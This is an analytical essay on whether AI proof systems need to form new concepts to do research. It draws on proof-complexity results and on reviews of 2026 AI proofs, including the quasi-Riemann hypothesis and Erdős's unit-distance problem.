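A checked proof is therefore enough to know a theorem, provided that somebody competent has also checked what the theorem means. This counts against premise 1, that research requires learning novel concepts, because a system that produced such proofs would add to mathematicians' knowledge even if it grasped nothing.

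### Whether checked proofs are all of research

In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré mocked the third claim by comparing the formalists' picture of mathematics to a legendary machine in Chicago that turned pigs into sausages. In that picture, axioms go in and theorems come out, and the mathematician needs to understand the process no more than the machine does. Poincaré held that people prove by logic but invent by intuition, and that inventing consists largely of choosing the few useful combinations from countless useless ones. Elsewhere he discussed a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, much like the one above, and thought a mathematician would call it a mere verification because it leads to nothing new.

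Poincaré was surely right that logic alone doesn't find proofs. But that is an objection only to machines that work by pure deduction, and language models don't. They propose steps, many of them wrong, and the kernel rejects the bad ones. This is much like Poincaré's own division between inventing and proving. The suggestion of √X was a good choice among many possibilities, whatever produced it.

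Rav objects that proofs carry mathematical knowledge, while theorems are more like headlines. In "Why Do We Prove Theorems?" (1999), he imagines a computer called Pythiagora that can instantly and infallibly determine whether any conjecture is true. Rav thinks this would be a disaster for mathematics. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, had led to powerful methods for studying primes, which were far more valuable to mathematicians than the answer would have been.

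At first, all anybody could learn from Alpöge's 17 million lines was "yes", as with Pythiagora's answer. But the lines also contain the methods, if people can extract them. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the argument to whole families of number fields, though the extension still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalised. So the method was usable before anyone could explain it from beginning to end. Rav can accept this, because he argues that the value lies in the method. But his argument therefore works better against an oracle than against an AI that writes proofs.

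The geometer William Thurston had a more practical worry, drawn from experience. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he recalls proving a series of strong results early in his career about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Mathematicians then left the field. They advised one another to stay out because Thurston was solving its open problems, and his papers gave them theorems without the way of thinking behind them. Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think as he did, and proved fewer theorems himself. He concluded that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do this.

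This counts heavily against the third claim. Thurston's theorems were correct and important, but producing them quickly still damaged the field, at least for a while. No machine was involved, and Thurston understood his proofs, so the damage can't have come from a lack of understanding in the prover. Understanding that only one person or one company's model has does the rest of the field little good until somebody passes it on.

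### Digesting the proof

For the Riemann hypothesis, that work began within a week. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Alpöge had predicted massive simplification, and even the longer edition is less than a fiftieth the length of the original. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed all six of Lean's kernels in five hours.

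Explaining the argument has gone more slowly. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into three stages. The first uses the chains of theta lifts to show that certain sums over the primes stay below roughly √x throughout arbitrarily late stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero with real part above ½ would push the sums over that limit. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs any zero on one side of the line where the real part is ½ with a zero on the other, so ruling out zeros on one side rules them out on both. Mathematicians understand the last two stages well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

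Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, concentrates on the zeta function. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language, but the November 22 version proves none of them outright. A 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude, also takes some steps on trust. Alpöge himself admits he has not mastered large parts of the proof. Mathematicians are still interested in it. Hundreds crowded into the lecture theatre when Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge on December 1, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

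Tao had argued in August that mathematicians should value this kind of work more than they do. In his essay, he starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it whenever it rewards the wrong thing. People can meet that goal with false proofs, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so someone has to write it up clearly. Even a clear paper does little if other mathematicians never absorb it into their own work. The last stage is what Tao calls canonicalization, in which the field replaces the first proof with the right one, states the result in its natural generality and puts it in the textbooks. He considers this stage the slowest, the hardest for AI to speed up, and the most valuable.

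For most of history, mathematicians didn't need to separate these goals, because a person who solved a hard problem usually understood something and could explain it. AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can digest them. He wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for exposition and refereeing. As a rule of thumb, he would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

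The Riemann proof is still incomplete by that rule, although nobody seriously doubts the theorem. The rule is a judgement about what mathematics should be for, and someone who only needed the theorem could reasonably ignore it. It also makes human understanding part of a finished proof, so no machine could complete one alone, however well it explained things. Tao's case doesn't depend entirely on that judgement. He points out that many applications become possible only after a theory has been digested, and that the AI tools learned from theories that generations of mathematicians had rebuilt and simplified. If so, even someone who cared only about producing more theorems would have a reason to want the proof understood. Alpöge seems to agree. McBurnett quotes him as saying that any real difficulty in mathematics is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment", meaning that the field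 still lacks the right concepts.

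## Why new definitions make proofs findable

If Alpöge is right that hard problems are a sign of missing concepts, then concepts matter for finding a proof, even though a kernel can check the proof without them. For a few simple problems, mathematicians can measure how much difference concepts make.

A chessboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Trying arrangements one by one takes a very long time, because there are many ways to nearly succeed. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Colour isn't part of the puzzle, so on a plain board someone would have to think of colouring the squares, but after that the proof takes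 two lines.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, proposed this puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for automatic provers. It is still hard for programs that search by cases. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that Kissat, a leading such program, produces a proof of more than 65 million steps for a 20 × 20 board, whereas the colouring argument is equally short for every even board size.

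### Pigeons and holes

Programs like Kissat work with variables that are either true or false, and with clauses, which are lists of alternatives such as "a or b or not c". Their proofs rely on a rule called resolution, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". This is safe because if x is false then A must hold, and if x is true then B must. If repeated use of the rule produces a clause with no alternatives, the original clauses can't all be true.

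A famously hard case is the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons can't each have one of n holes to themselves. Let x(p, h) mean that pigeon p is in hole h. With three pigeons and two holes, three clauses require each pigeon to be in a hole, such as "x(1, 1) or x(1, 2)". Six more prevent any two pigeons from sharing a hole, such as "not x(1, 1) or not x(2, 1)".

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of these proofs grows exponentially with n. A simple proof by cases takes 2ⁿ steps times a polynomial factor, which Haken's result shows is almost the best possible, according to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*.

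Stephen Cook had already found a way round the problem in 1976. He used extended resolution, a system from the 1960s in which a proof may introduce new variables as long as it defines them. Cook's definition, with the pigeons numbered from 1 to n + 1, is

x′(p, h) ↔ x(p, h) or (x(p, n) and x(n + 1, h)).

The new variables describe the arrangement after the last pigeon and the last hole are removed, with any pigeon that was in the last hole moved to the hole the last pigeon left. Suppose four pigeons could fit into three holes, with pigeon 1 in hole 3 and pigeon 4 in hole 2. After the change, pigeon 1 is in hole 2, and three pigeons fit into two holes. At each stage, the proof derives that the same rules hold for the new variables, with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. Repeating the step puts two pigeons into one hole, which the clauses rule out directly.

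*Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) counts the steps in Cook's proof and gives a shorter one. The shorter proof adds a second kind of definition, a variable that is true when no pigeon in a small group is in a given hole. In the table, 2ⁿ is only a rough estimate of the length of a proof by cases.

| Holes (n) | Clauses in the problem | 2ⁿ | Steps in Cook's proof | Steps in Grosof and colleagues' proof |
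|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 16 | 140 | 103 |
| 10 | 561 | 1,024 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
| 20 | 4,221 | 1,048,576 | 49,420 | 18,307 |
| 100 | 505,101 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

New definitions don't help at first, because for up to seven holes an ordinary solver with some tidying afterwards gives the shortest known proof. But the proofs soon grow too long for this to be practical. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (Bryant and Heule, 2021) reports that the solver Kissat got no further than 13 holes in 1,000 seconds.

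### Removing lemmas

A definition gives something complicated a short name, and a lemma lets a proof reuse a conclusion without deriving it again. Suppose a property P holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. Proving that P holds of 2³⁰ one number at a time takes more than a billion steps. But using the rule twice proves a lemma: if P holds of any x, it also holds of x + 2. Using that lemma twice proves the same for x + 4. The thirtieth such lemma shows that if P holds of x, it holds of x + 2³⁰, so the whole proof needs only about 60 applications of the rule and lemmas.

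Logicians call this use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to eliminate cuts from any proof in first-order logic, where "for all" ranges over objects but not over their properties. The resulting proof can be enormously longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), that gets taller from one theorem to the next. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. Lemmas save so much more here than in the doubling example because their statements also become more complex at each stage.

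### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete case in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a function on the positive whole numbers:

- f(m, 1) = 2
- f(1, n + 1) = f(1, n) + 2
- f(m + 1, n + 1) = f(m, f(m + 1, n))

These rules make f(1, n) equal to 2n, f(2, n) equal to 2ⁿ, and f(3, n) equal to a tower of n twos. f(4, 3) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos supposes that 1 has some property D, and that x + 1 has it whenever x does. It follows that f(5, 5) has D. But a first-order proof without cuts has to work up to f(5, 5) roughly one number at a time, so it would be too long for anyone to write down.

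A short proof becomes possible in higher-order logic, which allows statements about all sets or all properties. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested a version with two definitions. First, a set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Second, p(x, y) means that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set.

The main lemma is that if the numbers y for which p(x, y) holds form an inductive set, then so do the numbers y for which p(x + 1, y) holds. The numbers y for which p(1, y) holds form an inductive set, so applying the lemma four times shows that the same is true for p(5, y). Every inductive set contains 5, so p(5, 5) holds. The numbers with property D also form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

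No automatic prover could solve the problem from the axioms alone. Once the researchers supplied the two definitions, the prover E found a 45-step proof in 13.8 seconds, and two other provers also succeeded. With the two definitions combined into one, E needed 0.3 seconds. The provers found the lemmas themselves, including the main one, so people had to supply only the definitions. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) write that such provers still generally don't introduce the definitions they need.

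### How far speed and low cost go

These results limit how far AI's speed and low cost can make up for learning novel concepts poorly. Premise 3 says that nothing can make up for it, while the forum commenter of October 2025 expected speed and low cost to make up for AI's weaknesses. Suppose a search takes 2ⁿ steps for n holes. A machine 100 times faster and 1,000 times cheaper could take at most 100,000 times as many steps for the same time and money, which is enough for about 17 more holes. With Cook's definition, the proof for 100 holes is a file of moderate size.

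The chessboard has a similar gap. Bryant and colleagues expressed the colouring idea in a solver's proof format by defining counters that track the imbalance between the colours from one column to the next. The counters record only the remainder after division by 3, which is enough because the imbalance is 2. With these counters, the proof stays below a million steps for boards up to 140 × 140. A lemma that carries the count across a strip of several columns extends this to 318 × 318. With further lemmas, the proofs for boards of 380 × 380 and above are shorter than the list of clauses that states the problem.

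A single lemma can also replace a lot of computing on problems of ordinary size. In another test, Bryant and colleagues used a solver to try to prove that ten colours aren't enough to colour a 10 × 10 board if squares a queen's move apart must differ. The solver failed to finish within an hour. When they added the fact that every row, column and long diagonal must contain every colour, it finished in 12.5 seconds. Proving this lemma once and applying it to all 22 lines took 9,773 steps instead of 427,240.

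So premise 3 is right about one situation, where a proof is feasible only with a definition that a system lacks and can't produce. More computing of the same kind won't help there. The commenter's recipe of chaining earlier results together has the same problem, because the shortest chain might be far too long without a new definition.

But the results provide little evidence about learning from few examples, because Cook's definition is a single explicit line that anyone who knows "and" and "or" can use without seeing any examples. The results support a requirement to produce useful definitions, which is different from the requirement in premise 1 to learn novel concepts quickly.

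### Whether the bounds apply to AI

Each of these bounds holds only for a particular proof system, and there is usually more than one way to avoid repeating work. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives short pigeonhole proofs in Frege systems, which resemble textbook logic. These proofs need no new symbols because each line can be a complicated formula instead of a clause. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) gives short proofs that use neither extension nor cut, in a notation that lets formulas share their parts.

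Lean allows definitions, lemmas and statements about all properties, so none of the bounds above prevents a model from writing a short proof in it. No one has a general way to tell which open problems need a new definition. Even for extended resolution, *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) reported that no class of problems was known to lack short proofs and that "virtually nothing is known about how to select new variables".

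Producing new variables is easy, but choosing useful ones is hard, as with the definitions that the topology script prints. Bryant and Heule's program automatically defines a new variable for every node of the diagrams it uses to represent a problem. For a 340 × 340 chessboard, it defined more than 100 million. These are abbreviations that a patient enough person could replace with what they stand for, and hardly anyone would call them 100 million concepts. The program solved the board only because people had set it to work through the columns from left to right. With its two general-purpose strategies, it got no further than 20 × 20.

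The colouring of the chessboard is closer to a concept in the full sense. It explains why the dominoes don't fit and applies to other shapes. It also shows that a knight can't tour the whole board from one corner to the opposite one. The knight changes colour with every move, so after the 63 moves of a tour it would be on the other colour, but opposite corners have the same colour. A variable that a solver introduces for one size of board may be useful there but not transfer to other problems.

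Searching for a definition can take much less computation than searching for a proof without it. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 110 variables and so about 660,000 definitions of Cook's form, "a or (b and c)". A computer could easily list them all. But Cook's first step defines 90 variables at once, and choosing each definition separately would give about 660,000⁹⁰ combinations. Cook avoided this by writing one pattern that covers every pigeon and hole. A language model can write such patterns too, since they are much like a loop in a computer program.

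In 2022, Benzmüller and colleagues similarly argued that the definitions in Boolos's example are less surprising than they look. When a problem defines a function step by step, a prover could routinely define the inductive sets, and then a predicate that is true when the function's outputs belong to all of them. If they are right, a rule of thumb could produce definitions that seemed to require insight, at least for problems of this type.

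### Programs that form their own concepts

Attempts to automate the invention of concepts go back to Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from 1976. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and used some 250 rules of thumb to modify and combine them and to decide which to pursue. It arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture, but it proved nothing and ran out of interesting concepts fairly quickly. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed much of its success to Lisp, the language in which AM stored its concepts, because small changes to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics.

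DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solved programming tasks and added the parts that its solutions had in common to its library as new functions, which it then used on further tasks. One task was to sort a list of numbers. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search using only the original instructions would have taken more than 10⁷² years to find the program. DreamCoder found it because the library had made the program short. This is the same effect as in the pigeonhole proofs, except that here DreamCoder produced the definitions itself.

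Today's models that write Lean can use everything in its library, Mathlib. According to *Lean Finder* (2025), Mathlib contained over 230,000 theorems and 110,000 definitions. A model therefore needs to invent a definition only if mathematicians haven't already supplied it.

AI now adds lemmas to such libraries in large numbers. *Visored* (2026) describes a prover that accepts mathematics in a restricted form of ordinary language and translates it into Lean. The prover relies on a library of about 3,600 theorems and lemmas in 46,000 lines. For a large share of them, the system wrote the statement and left the proof blank, and Claude or OpenAI's Codex filled it in, one lemma at a time and without elaborate search. This saved a lot of work, but the models were given the statements they proved.

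Other systems propose the statements too. *MathlibLemma* (2026) looks for folklore lemmas, facts mathematicians rely on without stating, and uses language models to fill these gaps in the library. It contrasts this with generating plausible new facts at random. It also describes Lemmanaid, a 2025 system for the proof assistant Isabelle, in which a language model writes a template for a lemma. A symbolic program then completes the template and makes sure the result is well formed and not already in Isabelle's archive of proofs. Lemmas like these make later proofs shorter, but they mostly connect concepts people already have.

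*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program can build definitions as well as pose and prove statements. Most possible definitions are worthless, so the program needs a scoring rule to choose which ones to develop. Lenat wrote AM's rules for this by hand, whereas EvoAbstract uses a language model to write and improve the scoring rule. The resulting rules led to significantly better discovery of concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written rules did. But the useful concepts in these old subjects are well known and certainly appear in the language model's training data, so the result is only weak evidence that such a system would recognise a useful concept in a new field.

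Language models were mediocre at judging what is interesting in earlier tests. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4o predicted which research ideas experts would find interesting. GPT-4o scored about 0.67 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A model trained on the experts' ratings did no better overall, at 0.64, so the ratings may be hard to predict. A 2025 study also found that models didn't reliably match people's judgements of mathematical problems.

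*What makes a theorem interesting?* combines several criteria for how interesting a theorem or definition is. It finds that how much other results use a definition adds information about how interesting it is, but that usage adds no such information for theorems. A program can measure usage without having any taste, but only after it has tried to prove a good deal with the new definition.

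## What the AI proofs of 2026 were made of

If a missing definition can put a proof out of reach, an AI system that solves a famous open problem must have either supplied that definition or found a proof that uses only existing ones. Experts who have studied the proofs of the problems AI solved in 2026 mostly report that existing concepts were enough. The clearest example is a theorem that number theorists had expected to require new concepts.

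### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers written by an internal model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results and singles out the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis concerns zeros that lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Under the hypothesis, their real parts are all exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that some number below 1 is an upper limit for the real parts. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the strip, and that sliver gets narrower further up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the line at ½, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

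*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that, with this result, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below x is known to be off by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to roughly √x. For x = 10⁴⁰, the two bounds are about 10³⁵ and 10²⁰, out of about 10³⁸ primes. Even so, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker bound.

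The proof uses the Möbius function μ(n). It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The first ten values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. If the signs keep cancelling this well, the sum of the first X values stays far below X. But a zero with real part β would make some of these sums about as large as X^β. Showing that the sums never grow much faster than X^(7/8) would therefore exclude zeros beyond 7/8, but nobody knew how to show this directly.

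OpenAI's model used a different part of number theory, the study of cubic Gauss sums. For a prime p, each x from 0 to p − 1 gives a point on a circle of radius 1, at x³/p of a full turn, and the cubic Gauss sum is the sum of these points. When p is 7, the cubes leave remainder 0 once, 1 three times and 6 three times, so the sum is 1 + 6 cos(360°/7), or about 4.74. In the 19th century Ernst Kummer conjectured a pattern in these sums, but an early computer calculation of about 600 of them cast doubt on it (Quanta Magazine, 2022). In 1978 Samuel Patterson proposed an explanation of how the sums actually behave, and Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn proved it in 2021. According to SciTechDaily, they succeeded after finding and removing a barrier in a tool that Roger Heath-Brown had developed for this purpose in 2000.

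In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) outlines how the AI proof connects the two subjects. The proof replaces the single Möbius sum with a family of sums, each weighted by a symbol that records how numbers relate to sixth powers in modular arithmetic. Poisson summation, a standard formula that turns a sum over evenly spaced points into a sum over frequencies, converts these into cubic Gauss sums. These sums have a symmetry that Tomio Kubota and Patterson worked out in the 1970s. Applying this symmetry turns the family based on sixth powers into one based on squares, and mathematicians already knew that the terms of that family cancel well on average.

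A shorter proof by Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, makes the logic easier to follow, though its boundary is only 599/600. Ji uses fourth powers and builds one large sum that depends on X, then estimates it in two ways:

- Estimated directly, with Poisson summation and a symmetry of quartic Gauss sums, the whole sum is at most about X^1.1146.
- Split into parts, the same sum equals S(X), a smoothed relative of the Möbius sum, times a factor of about X^0.1163, plus some errors.

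Dividing by the factor shows that, apart from the errors, S(X) is at most about X^0.9983. The errors are very slightly larger, at X^(599/600), so they set the final bound. This is only slightly better than the obvious estimate of about X, but a zero with real part above 599/600 would make S(X) exceed it for some values of X.

### Whether the proof contains a new concept

Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, described it to Quanta as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for bounding such families of sums, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Xie judges the overall design to be a combination, "leaning new". Xie relied on Claude for the initial reading and the comparison with earlier literature, so Dunn's opinion deserves more weight.

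By any of these accounts, the proof is a recombination, since it reaches a new result by connecting known ideas. But the connection seems to work as an idea in its own right. The original argument used features specific to one number system, and Ji rebuilt it in another. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) started from the 7/8 result and used additional estimates to move the boundary slightly, from 0.875 to 0.8748867. If a concept is something that people can understand and build on, the link between Möbius sums and cubic Gauss sums is at least close to being one, even though it introduces no new kind of object.

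Less is known about what people contributed while the AI was producing the proof. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of its results, and this isn't one of them. Leech and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computing than the others. People's contributions before and after are clearer. Dunn says in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that he had not expected to see his tools in the proof. He believes that a second OpenAI manuscript, with the weaker boundary 11/12, is correct, and he has been working with other mathematicians to find out why its argument works. The theorem is no longer in doubt, because the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November implies it.

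### The rest of the October release

The release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, by the count Leech and colleagues use. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average result at about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000.

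Xie examined 38 of the problems, chosen for their prominence, and looked for new devices in the proofs. The proofs often applied an established theorem in a field where nobody seemed to have used it. For example, mathematicians had long wondered whether Thompson's group F, an infinite group, is amenable. A group is amenable if it contains finite pieces that hardly change when the group's basic operations shift them. The AI proof that F is not amenable uses a 1983 theorem about an infinite-dimensional ball. Every continuous map from a finite-dimensional ball to itself leaves some point in place, but in infinite dimensions some well-behaved maps move every point by at least a fixed distance. The proof uses such a map to assign a point of the ball to each group element, then shows that if F were amenable, certain averages would have to agree, which is impossible.

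Other devices looked new to Xie, including a transfer between kinds of colouring in one paper's proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly 1 apart always get different colours. The AI proof shows that if any such five-colouring exists, then so does one of a much better-behaved kind, and rules that out. A natural approach is to look for a finite set of points that already needs six colours, but the only finite figure this proof needs is the seven-point Moser spindle. Xie found no new foundational theory, kind of mathematical object or conjecture in the 38 cases.

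The labels are provisional because Xie's literature searches were incomplete and several devices turned out to resemble earlier work that the papers don't cite. In one case, the published summary of the model's reasoning cites a related study six times, but the finished paper never mentions it. Closer reading could move more of the "new" devices into the other category.

Some of them can still be reused. One paper proves a lower bound on the size of certain three-layer logical circuits, using a new lemma about what happens when some inputs are fixed at random. Xie reports using that lemma to extend the result to circuits of any fixed depth. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits the papers with clever new ideas and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them.

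Understanding the AI proofs may take a while. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of the 722 papers as unreadable and says a journal would reject them without review. It also notes that by mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn at least three papers and corrected 12 others. So the experts' view that these proofs recombine known ideas rests on the small share that anyone has studied closely.

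### Points at distance 1

The first AI proof to impress mathematicians in general came in May. It concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Shrinking the grid can give more. Among points with whole-number coordinates, each has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns those 12 distances into 1. Other numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, but the number of ways grows very slowly. The best grids give only n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives essentially more pairs.

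An OpenAI model disproved this. OpenAI (2026) explains that the old construction depends on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. There, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and factorisations like this produce the extra ways of writing a number as a sum of two squares. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries. It used Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew this theory well, but nobody had expected it to matter for points in the plane. For infinitely many n, the new arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, with δ fixed. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the number of points has to grow by a factor of about 2⁷¹ before the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles.

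The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems without special software for searching through proof strategies. People chose the collection, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

Opinions of the proof's originality varied. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Daniel Litt called it the only interesting result AI had so far produced on its own. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca was less impressed, arguing that every technique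 in the proof already existed and only the combination was new.

These judgements are compatible, because applying that theory to that problem was an original idea even though none of the theory was new. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public record of solutions to Erdős's problems, gave "a moderated yes" when he asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. They have learned that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than they suspected. But The Decoder reports that he also thinks the proof offers nothing fundamentally new on the geometric side.

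Gowers later observed, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution itself. Mathematicians treat one another the same way. Someone who proves a theorem with Golod–Shafarevich theory cites Golod and Shafarevich but gets the credit for the theorem.

A smaller result that spring took even less human input. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of another Erdős problem and nothing else. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's framing in terms of probability. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model took a different approach and that its proof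 fills less than a page. The human framing may have been part of the difficulty. Jared Lichtman, a specialist, compared the proof to those in "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God keeping the best proof of every theorem.

### Proofs that continued human work

Other results look more like the next step in a line of research than like distant connections. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether smooth solutions always stay smooth. The proof that OpenAI announced in September shows that smooth solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the AI used. De Toffoli and Duede describe the heated dispute that followed over how much of the achievement belonged to people.

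One such case is OpenAI's proof about quantum parallel repetition, in which two players who share entangled particles play many copies of a game at once. If they can't win one copy with certainty, their chance of winning all of them should fall exponentially as the number of copies grows. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved only a much slower fall. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof begins where his paper left off and gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that he thinks specialists in two other fields probably already knew between them. He presumes that the proof is correct but expects to need time to digest it. About a month earlier, he had tried the same problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

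This is a clear example of recombination, and it shows that recombination isn't necessarily easy. The techniques had been available for ten years, but using them together required knowing both subjects. Few people do, whereas language models are trained on the literature of both.

Credit was also a problem with the Yang–Mills equations, which describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but wrote in its report (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof builds on. A reader who doesn't know about that work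 will naturally overestimate how much the model invented.

In November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system found a proof on the third day of its run. Lean has checked the proof, and Aaronson reports that human experts have read and understood it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not reached that stage, so AI proofs vary a good deal in how hard they are to understand.

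### The two tests from 2025

Bouchard asked for new proofs based on the mathematical literature. The proofs of 2026 pass that test if people are allowed to choose the theorems. They are new and rely heavily on the literature, and mathematicians had wanted many of them for decades.

People chose nearly all the theorems. In one exception, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, including what to prove. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to the zeta function.

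The forum commenter's forecast has held up well on the outcome but less well on the method. OpenAI did collect open problems in bulk, and Yuen's case is a fair example of chaining earlier results together. But nobody first translated the whole literature into Lean, as the forecast's method required. OpenAI's model wrote papers in ordinary mathematical prose, and 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. The forecast has about ten months left to run, and a strict judge would not yet call it correct.

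Neither outcome supports premise 1, that research requires learning novel concepts from few examples. The AI proofs used old concepts that had presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. So at least one kind of research, proving theorems that other people have stated, is possible without much of that learning. The proofs don't show whether models would do as well with a theory that appeared last month in a single paper.

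### Counting the failures

Companies announce successes, so it is hard to tell how often their systems fail. For the October release, OpenAI also gave figures for its attempts. Leech and colleagues report that the company had posed about 4,000 major open problems to the model. The 372 in the release are about 9% of these, and the roughly 234 claimed full solutions are about 6%. An earlier announcement included a success rate of 45%, but that may have been for a quite different set of problems.

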